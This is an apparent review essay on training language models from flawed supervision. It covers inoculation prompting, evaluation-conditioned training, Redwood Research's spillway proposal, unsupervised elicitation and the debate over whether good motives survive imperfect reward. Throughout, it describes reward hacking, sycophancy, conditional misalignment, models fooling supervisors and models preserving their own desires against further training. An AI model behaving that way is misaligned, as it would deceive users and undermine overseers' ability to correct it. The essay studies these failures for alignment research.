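If W and O are both 1, this is 1 with no pull, falls to 0.5 when η is 1, and rises back towards 1 as η increases further. No value of η brings it to zero, and adding more labels doesn't either, because the student ends up between two wrong answers.

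Their alternative, called refinement, has four steps.

1. Put some of the weak model's questions and answers into a prompt as examples.
2. Add a new training question and ask the original strong model to answer it.
3. Repeat this for the other training questions.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers.

With this method, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and named the right actor. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in their framework, refinement overcomes the limitation of direct fine-tuning. They also used refinement to improve mathematical reasoning.

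This is compatible with the misfit bound. The blends of the strong model's concepts form a convex set that contains the desired behaviour, so replacing the weak labels with the nearest blend would remove mistakes, as Charikar and colleagues describe. Ordinary fine-tuning is not restricted to that set, so it can learn the mistakes too. Nobody can list all the concepts inside a language model, but asking the model to answer again keeps its new labels within its existing behaviour.

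The proof assumes that the weak model's mistakes do not resemble any other concept the strong model has. If the strong model also has a concept of a pirate who gets films wrong, it might infer that concept from the examples instead of the intended one. With human labels, the equivalent danger is that the model infers a concept of what people would believe, which is the human simulator.

### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

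If students drop some of their teachers' mistakes and keep others, two equally accurate teachers can produce very different students. Li and Cai prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) for students that learn linearly from their labels. In their example, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error can be 3 or 6, depending on the teacher.

These figures could arise if the student has an unavoidable error of 2, because it cannot represent part of the truth, and the teachers' error of 5 has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. If the student cannot represent the larger part, it inherits only the smaller one, and its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it cannot represent the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its teachers'.

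A developer who gives more accurate teachers more weight can therefore choose badly, because a teacher with a large error that the student would filter out may be more useful than one with a small error that the student would learn in full. Li and Cai tested this only on artificial data, with squared error and linear students. They leave open how often developers who rely on accuracy would choose badly in practice.

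They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot show whether a student has improved on its teacher. In their example, the teacher's answers include a pattern that the student cannot represent and therefore drops. If the pattern is part of the truth, the student's error is 4.25 and the teacher's is 3.25. If the truth contains the opposite pattern, the student's error is 8.25 and the teacher's is 11.25. The inputs, the teacher's answers, the student's answers and the disagreement between them are identical in both cases.

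The misfit bound does not apply to either world, because the truth lies outside the student's set. But the developer cannot tell this from the available data.

### Checking the conditions with a human supervisor

Whoever the supervisor is, developers control some of these conditions, including the student's penalty, the number of labels, when to stop training and whether to train only the final layer. They can also measure how often the student disagrees with a person on questions it was not trained on. But they cannot confirm from the disagreement that the student is able to learn the correct answers, so they don't know whether it has dropped the person's mistakes or something the person got right.

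Developers can partly check expansion without knowing any correct answers. They can write paraphrases of a question and test whether the student treats them alike. They can also show both versions to the person. If the versions mean the same thing but the person answers them differently, at least one answer must be wrong. But this check would miss a mistake that the person makes on every version. Measuring expansion as Lang and colleagues did requires correct labels, so developers would have to measure it on questions with known answers and assume it holds for the rest.

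The results that depend on how the teacher learned are even harder to apply. A developer cannot look up a person's ridge penalty, or their number of weights or training examples. Asking someone the same questions repeatedly shows how inconsistent they are, but not how far their consistent answers are from the truth. A developer can measure their calibration only on questions with known answers. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which select trustworthy labels, rely on the teacher's internal activity. Human raters do not supply this, so such methods may need a substitute for it.

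Even a few correct answers can help a great deal. Li and Cai show that choosing how much weight to give each of ten supervisors requires estimating at most nine unknown quantities, however large the student is. But the questions with known answers must cover the kinds of cases where the supervisors' errors matter. A random sample may contain no examples of a rare kind, and adding questions without known answers does not make up for their absence.

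## Training methods that change what a model learns from flawed feedback

Developers who have no correct answers to add can still change the prompts paired with the flawed ones. Suppose a supervisor approves whenever a model tells a user that their sum is right, even if the sum is wrong. A model trained on this signal will probably learn to agree with users in general. But if every training prompt also states that the user's sum is correct, the model can fit the signal equally well by learning to follow that statement. Once the statement is removed, only a model that learned to agree with users in general would still tell them that wrong sums are right.

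Most of the methods below leave the supervisor's mistakes in the data and add something else that could explain them, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn the mistakes as a general habit.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they trained it on the same answers but began each prompt with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the added instruction was about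 capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one dataset, each example program hard-coded the expected result of the single test shown in the prompt, so it passed that test but failed on other inputs. The inoculation prompts asked for such programs. With two of the four prompt wordings, the model solved more problems correctly than before fine-tuning, even though every training example hard-coded its result. The researchers think the model still learned correct Python syntax and the habit of following instructions. The flaws in the other three datasets were a false rule about restaurant reviews, agreement with users about arithmetic, and rudeness. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all three, with little loss of the skill the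 data also taught.

Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and use. The prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training usually inoculated best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy about arithmetic, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt far less effective.

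Wichers and colleagues trained their models to copy existing answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, so a prompt that requests cheating may produce more cheating. Recontextualisation, which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one prompt when the model writes an answer and a different one when it learns from that answer. For instance, the model can answer an ordinary prompt, and the training update then treats the answer as a reply to a prompt that requests the misbehaviour. The model never sees this request while writing, so the request cannot encourage extra cheating. Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualisation reduces reward hacking without changing the reward.

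### Explaining away

When two causes could account for the same fact, evidence for one weakens the case for the other. A wet pavement suggests rain, but much less so if a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. Statisticians call this explaining away, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use it to account for inoculation prompting. Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each answer's probability by a factor of e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of logarithms of scores for separate concepts, which turns the factor into a product:

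e^(reward/λ) = (helpfulness score × accuracy score × flattery score × …)^(1/λ).

The developers wanted the first two scores, but the third, the flattery score, is there because raters like flattery. A prompt that asks for flattery makes flattering answers more likely before any training. The prompt therefore has the same effect as the flattery score, and training only has to teach what the prompt doesn't already produce.

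Suppose a model hard-codes 10% of its programs, and 90% of the training examples are hard-coded. To match the data, ordinary training has to raise the model's odds of hard-coding from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If an inoculation prompt raises the model's rate to 75%, or odds of 3:1, training only has to multiply the odds by 3. If the same multiplication carries over once the prompt is removed, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the model hard-codes 25% of its programs instead of 90%.

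Tan and colleagues had already proposed something similar, that a prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. They tested this by teaching a small model that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations could inoculate the model only after it had learned the associations.

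The product formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. If detailed answers also tend to be accurate, cancelling the reward for detail will cancel some of the reward for accuracy.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by planting five traits, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, in a small part of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits, as did subtracting a score for the trait from the reward and pushing the model's internal activity towards the trait during training. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was present throughout a text.

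### What inoculation leaves behind

Wichers and colleagues list several limits of their method. The designer must know about the unwanted behaviour before training to be able to ask for it. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when prompted to, which could make them easier to misuse.

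The designer does not need to know the flaw exactly. Training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave much more widely. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this spread in three datasets with one general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Bhalla and colleagues look for flaws before training by comparing the internal features that a model activates on preferred and rejected answers, then listing the concepts that best separate the two. On Dolci, a public collection of preferences, this led them to discover that training on the data weakened a model's resistance to prompts designed to get round its safeguards. A person still has to decide which of the listed concepts are mistakes.

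Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler, using inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard test questions, but the broad misbehaviour returned when a test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if the test prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The misbehaviour was less frequent, but still occurred, when the models learned from their own answers or when the training examples included reasoning.

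The training data do not rule this out. Every example that contained the request also contained the bad behaviour, so the model had no examples showing how close a later prompt had to be to the original request to trigger that behaviour. Anthropic has used inoculation when training its commercial models with reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested similar conditions, though on a small scale and without reinforcement learning.

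Inoculation prompting has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) taught Llama 3.3 70B to cheat on coding problems. When trained with inoculation prompts, the model misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that never learned to cheat. They also cite an outside replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

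### Describing the evaluator

An inoculation prompt describes what the model should do wrong. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead describe the person or system that judges the answer. Their method has three steps.

1. Add a label to each training prompt that describes the evaluator, including its bias or weakness.
2. Train on that evaluator's flawed signal in the usual way. The label helps to predict which answers earn approval, so the model learns to use it.
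3. When people use the model, add a label that describes a better evaluator than any it met in training.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered political prompts from strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative viewpoints. When writing as a progressive, it argued well for progressive positions and badly for conservative ones, and it did the reverse when writing as a conservative. Llama 3.1 8B learned from these answers, then responded to 1,350 new pairs of prompts that approached an issue from opposite sides. The label now described an unbiased evaluator, which the training data had never included. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the two responses in each pair were even-handed.

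In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to check whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. Half of the users' answers were wrong. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was. The training labels gave suggestibility as a percentage from 33% to 100%, and in the final test the label was 0%.

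In both experiments, a control group trained with the labels shuffled, so that they no longer matched the evaluators.

| | Ordinary training | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrongful agreement on sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

The shuffled labels did not help, so the benefit came from the match between label and evaluator, not from the extra text. In the political test, the most even-handed model was the one not trained on the biased answers. Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage, so they would be worth using only if the biased data also taught something valuable. The labelled model refused least often, in 0.5% of its responses compared with 8.7% for the untrained model. Harris and colleagues treat the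 political scores as a rough indication, because closely related models wrote the training answers and graded the results.

On sums, the rate of wrongful agreement seems to be a share of all questions, because it and accuracy add up to 100% for the untrained model. Half of the users' answers were wrong, so a rate of 47.9% means that the ordinarily trained model accepted nearly all of the wrong ones. The improved rate of 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and in three of them the model kept its original sycophancy. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%.

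Both tests were easier than supervising a model whose evaluators all reward the same mistake. An unbiased evaluator falls between a moderate progressive and a moderate conservative, so the training data had examples on either side of it. In the arithmetic test, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it both earned 1 point on average, so a model without labels gained nothing by being truthful. But correcting the user earned more whenever suggestibility was below 67%, which was half the time. The labels let the model tell good feedback from bad, and the final test required it to go further in a direction that some of the feedback had already rewarded.

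Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the labels will contain mistakes, which a model may also learn. They reply that it is easier to describe accurately how feedback is given than to give feedback that accurately reflects what people want. The second is that a model may read the label as a clue to who is really judging it, and could discount a description of an ideal evaluator because none exists. They expect models to take such a label at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain. They have not compared the method with inoculation prompting experimentally.

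### A harmless outlet for reward hacking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) makes a third proposal. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers would choose which motivation reward hacking will strengthen. This motivation would act like a dam's spillway, which carries off flood water that might otherwise break the dam. Developers would give the model a desire to score well on its current task, by whatever scoring rule they announce. If the reward later favours cheating, the cheating would fit this desire, so training should strengthen the desire instead of a more dangerous motivation, such as a desire for power.

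When people use the model, the developers tell it that it will get the top score whatever it does. Its wish for a high score is then already satisfied and gives it no reason to cheat, so its other motivations guide what it does. Redwood Research compares the wish to hunger, which stops driving behaviour after a meal.

The plan fails if the model's desire for a high score has replaced every better motivation by then. It also fails if the model has learned particular tricks as reflexes, because promising a score does not change a reflex. A model that learned its skills in pursuit of a score may also stop trying hard once the score is guaranteed.

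The proposal has had one early test, in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* (2026). The experimenters trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with the intended motivation. They then gave it 200 examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score, reasons about its score, and decides to cheat. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding problems that each had a faulty test, so only cheating earned a reward. Finally, they guaranteed the model's score and measured how often it cheated on new problems.

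| Method | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
| Documents and 200 examples | about 10% |
| Documents only | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that named the trick | about 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, since the inoculated models had no special training before reinforcement learning. The 200 examples also used the trick that the coding problems later rewarded. A developer who knows the trick could often filter out answers that use it, or penalise them. Inoculation might still be useful in that case if the rest of the answer is worth learning from, or if training against a cheating detector might teach the model to cheat in ways the detector misses.

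It is doubtful that the model acquired the intended motivation. Readers of the LessWrong version pointed out that it might only have learned to cheat under one prompt, without carrying the habit over to a different one. They asked for test prompts that differed from the training prompt by only a few words, and for a comparison with ordinary training. When no score was guaranteed, the model also cheated on simple problems whose tests were correct. An honest solution would have earned full marks on these, so aiming for a high score does not explain the cheating. The experimenters attributed it to their 200 examples, none of which showed PRISM-4 solving a problem honestly.

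Jose and Stastny's experiments give a further reason to doubt Redwood Research's plan. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than a model that had not been trained on the documents. In another experiment, similar documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Redwood Research's plan has to create a motivation to score highly and also break the existing link between cheating and malice.

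The final prompt has less to do in the spillway method than in evaluation-conditioned training. It only has to convince the model that its score is 1, whereas the label for the ideal evaluator might describe a person who spends 100,000 hours evaluating one answer. However, the spillway method depends on good motivations surviving training, and evaluation-conditioned training does not.

### Labels without a supervisor

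Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, remove the supervisor's labels altogether. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model itself finds coherent, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives each set the score

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions,

where α is a weight. The first part is high if the model can predict any label from the rest. It would also be high if every label were the same, and the second part helps to rule that out.

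A model might have to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. To avoid contradictions, it must give each claim and its reverse opposite labels, which leaves four possible sets of labels. In two of them, the labels also predict each other well, because honesty and correct code are either both labelled more harmless than their alternatives or both less harmless. The choice between those two sets depends on the model's understanding of the word "harmless".

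Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less and less often as the search continues.

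Because the search can revisit old labels, starting with eight wrong ones lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

Llama 3 models trained this way judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels. The correct answers for that task were majority votes of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can beat a single annotator, but the test could not have revealed a mistake that most annotators share.

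The best evidence that the method can outperform people comes from a task people do poorly, which is deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's judgement. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about as highly overall as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher ratings on chat and safety and lower ratings on mathematics and code. An earlier summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart, so the more cautious conclusion is that the method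 matches human supervision.

### Coherent but wrong

The method can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without telling it about this preference. It did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. Even very noisy labels from a supervisor would have contained some information about the reader's preference.

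A concept other than truth may also be more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested an algorithm similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested several methods that look for truth in a model's internal activity and methods that train on easy questions with known answers.

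In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the model had to say whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were correct.

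Labels that sort statements by political leaning are coherent because they predict each other and need not contradict each other, so a search for coherent labels would not rule them out. The same is true of labels that describe what people believe, which are the answers a human simulator would give.

The methods also did poorly when at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe. No method that learned from that set ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Methods that did well on mathematics were about as confident there as on political opinions, which have no correct answer. Combining methods helped in some cases, but not reliably.

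Canavan and colleagues warn that when people use such methods without correct answers, a failure could go undetected until it did serious harm. One example is using them to spot an AI system that breaks the law in ways nobody would notice. Wen and colleagues still expect humans to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it has interpreted them as intended.

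## The argument over whether good motivations can outlast a flawed signal

Redwood Research's spillway plan works only if a model still has its better motivations after training has rewarded it for cheating. Alignment researchers disagree about how likely that is. Suppose a model has learned to answer honestly, but its supervisor rates flattering answers higher. On one view, the model may stay honest, because training strengthens habits of thought rather than making high ratings the model's goal. On the other, every such rating weakens the honest habit a little, until a motive that earns higher ratings replaces it.

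### Reward as a cause of motives

The hopeful case draws heavily on *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), in which Alex Turner argues that reward causes an agent's motives but need not be what the agent wants. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that try to maximise reward, and Turner, who wrote a doctorate on the theory of the subject, used to believe this himself.

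His first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person comes to care about both. A person who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might instead come to care about reward.

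Turner then imagines a trainer who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations the robot was running at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot later works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since nothing it has learned was about getting the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

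One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for seeking red objects as strongly as for seeking reward. Another objection rests on theorems that some learning algorithms always find the behaviour with the highest reward. Those theorems assume the learner explores every option. By the same reasoning, Turner says, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, but people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug.

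This gives some hope for a model with a flawed supervisor. If honest answers earn most of the reward early in training, training strengthens honest reasoning. The supervisor would rate flattery higher, but an honest model will seldom try it, so training will seldom reward it.

However, Turner's claim is narrower than that hope. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a program's tests may not be one, because its goal may be only to make the tests pass. Turner wrote in 2025 that language models often cheat in this way but show little sign of pursuing reward for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude in stages into rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. But a model that is indifferent to reward can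 still have become dishonest, and its user is still left with a program that doesn't work.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent early in reinforcement learning would have no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He later accepted that pretraining already exposes a language model to text about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

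### How a better-scoring motive takes over

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) accepts much of Turner's account but reaches a less reassuring conclusion. If training strengthens whatever led to reward, then motives that lead to higher-scoring behaviour gain influence at the expense of others.

Suppose a model is trained to program, and its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong. A model motivated to write correct code fails those tests, so it scores lower than one motivated to pass every test and get a high score from the reward model. The higher-scoring model doesn't have to be motivated by reward itself, because a set of smaller motives, one for each flaw in the scoring, would earn just as much.

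A patchwork of habits contains none suited to a kind of task that is new to the model. If the model can still predict what would score well on such a task, training strengthens general reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that general reward-seeking can displace the patchwork when the training tasks are varied, provided that learning on one task carries over to others.

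Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that good motivations survive a flawed signal. Developers stop training long before a model's behaviour maximises its reward, and many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would be rewarded, because they never tried them. An honest motive could also survive alongside lesser motives that take over where honesty would reduce the reward. That would be a poor outcome, though, because the model would be dishonest in exactly the cases its supervisor misjudges.

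A rough calculation shows that how quickly a model learns to flatter depends heavily on how often it flatters at the start. Suppose that, on questions where flattery scores higher than honesty, each flattering answer raises the model's odds of flattering on the next such question by 1%. A model that starts by flattering on 1% of these questions will flatter on half of them after about 10,000. A model that starts at 0.01% needs about a million, because it rarely flatters and so is rarely rewarded for it. If such questions make up 1% of the training data, the totals are 1 million and 100 million training questions. Real training is less regular, and what the model learns from another task could raise the starting rate at once.

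### Which motive comes first

A model's starting rate depends on what it learned earlier. This was a central point in an online exchange between Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano. They compared two motives that training on human ratings might produce, "follow instructions" and "do things that the instruction-giver would rate highly". Both earn high ratings as long as the rater judges well.

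Ngo expected instruction-following to come first. He argued that early in training, a model has little information about what its overseer can see, or even whether it has an overseer, and may not have a concept of reward, while instructions are given to it directly. He also doubted that later training would change the model's motives much. Rewards for work that takes months arrive too rarely to teach a model that isn't already motivated to do it, so there would be too little of this training to replace the model's original motives.

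Christiano replied that models already seemed to respond to the quirks of their labellers and to have simple representations of how people were judging them. He thought modest extra training could change a great deal. For instance, a model trained to predict one day ahead would probably do badly at 100 days, but some fine-tuning might improve it greatly.

Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone would notice the wrong motive. Ngo pointed out that people will study an important AI system far more closely than they can study each training example, perhaps with whole academic disciplines devoted to it. If a model trained on quick ratings also does well on slow, careful tests it never trained on, a simple wish for high ratings cannot explain the result, though a quite specific version of that wish could. Christiano worried that a model with the specific version would pass the careful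 tests too. Developers then could not tell which training methods produce the good motive, because models with good and bad motives would behave alike for as long as anyone was checking.

Ngo had no strong opinion on how likely a model was to learn to want high ratings. He objected that much depended on the idea of "natural" generalisation, which Christiano had not explored in the post that started the exchange, and Christiano agreed. Christiano had argued against pessimists that the chance of a good outcome, if people really try, is at least 25% or 50%, and he was happy to argue against optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%. His best comparison was breeding animals to be helpful, which he thought plausible but challenging. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful while becoming moderately smarter and then helps to train the next.

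Pretraining has since weakened Ngo's argument about timing, as it did Turner's. The text a language model learns from before anyone rates its answers covers raters, rewards and flattery, but also honesty and following instructions. Because the model has already learned the ideas behind both motives, the dispute is now about whether training leads it to seek high ratings or to be honest and follow instructions.

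### Too much shaping and too little

If good motives tend to come first and bad ones later, developers could stop changing a model's motives at the right moment. Steven Byrnes explains why this is hard in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers a future brain-like AI with separate learning processes for beliefs and desires. For example, learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, while enjoying a new activity creates a desire to do it again.

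If training shapes an AI's desires too much, they will fit the reward so closely that they include the reward's errors. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI may come to want approval by any means, including kidnapping people's families to force people to approve. To avoid this, developers could freeze the AI's desires and let its beliefs keep changing. Freezing the whole system would also stop it from learning about the world, which would make it of little use.

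Ordinary early stopping would halt training at a set time, but Byrnes doubts that it would work. It helps in prediction tasks when a model learns the true pattern before the mistakes. Byrnes compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require an AI to keep track of what another person believes, so the honest rule isn't clearly simpler. He expects the AI to learn the dishonest rule first, because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys the person. Training would then have no good stopping point, since the AI's motives would be wrong from the first update. He also doesn't think a KL penalty addresses the problem, because it restrains the model's behavior rather than its motives.

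Stopping training early enough to avoid fitting the errors creates other problems. The smaller one is that the AI's desires then depend on accidents, such as the order of its training tasks or the random numbers it started from. An AI might also preserve its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. Turner expects the tidying robot to do this, and whether this is good or bad for the developers depends on what the AI wanted at the time.

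The larger problem is that ideas such as "human flourishing" or "corrigibility" (roughly, willingness to accept human correction) become unclear in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might fit some connotations of "corrigibility" and not others. A person who is unsure about such a case can keep consulting their own feelings. An AI that merely had one of these ideas marked as desirable would have no such feelings, and Byrnes fears it would make blatant mistakes.

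### Why compassion survives

Byrnes uses human compassion as an example of a motive that lasts. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a series of bargains that nobody else will ever know about. On the first day, pressing a button would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and protect 100,000 people from HIV, and he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and he refuses.

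An AI in a laboratory might occasionally break a rule without getting caught. Each time, it would get what it wanted without a penalty, so it would learn that undetected rule-breaking is good and move on to worse offences. Byrnes might have progressed from specks of dust to whole planets in the same way.

Part of his explanation is that he would find the thought of the aliens suffering unpleasant even if nobody detected the harm, and in his account the brain treats that feeling as negative reward. The AI's reward, by contrast, depends only on what its overseers can observe.

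Byrnes also suggests that people learn what compassion responds to while others are physically present, from faces, voices and touch. When nobody is there, the brain keeps using what it has learned but stops adjusting it. Someone who gains by cheating an absent friend therefore does not gradually learn that the friend's suffering doesn't matter. This mechanism prevents changes to desires only when the lesson would be bad, whereas early stopping ends all such changes at once.

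By analogy, developers might let feedback change a model's honesty only where the supervisor can judge well. They would need to know where that is, and it is far from clear how they could separate honesty from everything else a language model learns. Byrnes's account of the brain is a hypothesis that he describes as simplified, and he offers no plan for building an AI based on it.

One reader questioned whether an AI needs human instincts. The reader pointed out that Claude already reasons in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it must have picked up from human writing and later training. Much of human morality comes from culture too. Concern for strangers on the scale utilitarians recommend hardly existed before the 18th century, yet some people now feel it deeply.

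### Reality corrects beliefs but not aims

Yudkowsky observed that failed predictions correct false beliefs, while nothing similar corrects bad goals. This also applies after training ends. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with a 2. When the model later designs a bridge, its figures conflict or the simulated bridge falls down. Because its goal is a working design, the model looks for the error and learns to distrust its hunch.

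Suppose other flawed data has taught a model to be nice, but also to make people depend on it. The model may notice this about itself, but the flaw doesn't cause an obvious failure, such as a bridge falling down. Whether the model tries to change depends on what else it wants, and it might keep the wish for dependence and drop the niceness. People also try to correct some of their evolved tendencies and not others. A student whose heart races in an exam tries to calm down, because an instinct that once helped people escape from tigers now gets in the way. But few people who use contraception feel that they should correct their desires to suit evolution.

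Capability and honesty also differ in how training affects them. Clear thinking helps with almost any task, so even a badly designed task tends to make a model more capable, and a model that learns to fool its supervisor becomes cleverer in the process. But a task makes a model more honest only if someone has designed it to reward honesty.

This is a good reason to expect mistakes in a model's motives to last longer than mistakes in its beliefs, but it does not show how large those mistakes will be. A model that wants to be honest and notices that it flatters people has a reason to stop. The correction works if the better motive is already the stronger one, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

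### Is adequate good enough?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that models' motives will probably be imperfect and perhaps very strange. He is replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that powerful AI with such motives would take over the world and fill it with things of no value to people. Carlsmith thinks they conclude that motives must be exactly right only because they assume an AI that reshapes the whole future to suit its goals. An AI that follows instructions and turns down harmful options can be safe with more flawed motives.

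Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier doesn't identify cats in quite the way people do, and it misclassifies some carefully altered pictures that would fool no person, but it can still be reliable on ordinary new photographs. Using it to produce the most cat-like image possible is much harder, because the search would exploit every flaw in the classifier, just as optimising a policy exploits the flaws in a reward model. Carlsmith thinks refusing harmful actions is more like recognising cats than producing that image. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

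A model might have a motive that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, but it doesn't follow that either will lie when it matters. The risk depends on whether schmonesty and honesty differ in situations the model actually encounters, and whether the result is disastrous or merely odd.

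The comparison with cats sets aside the dangers of inaccurate training data and of models that deliberately hide their motives. But with a flawed signal, the training data is inaccurate by definition. A classifier that learned from people who mistook foxes for cats would mislabel ordinary pictures of foxes. So Carlsmith's reply shows that an imperfect copy of a good motive may be good enough, but not that a flawed signal will produce such a copy.

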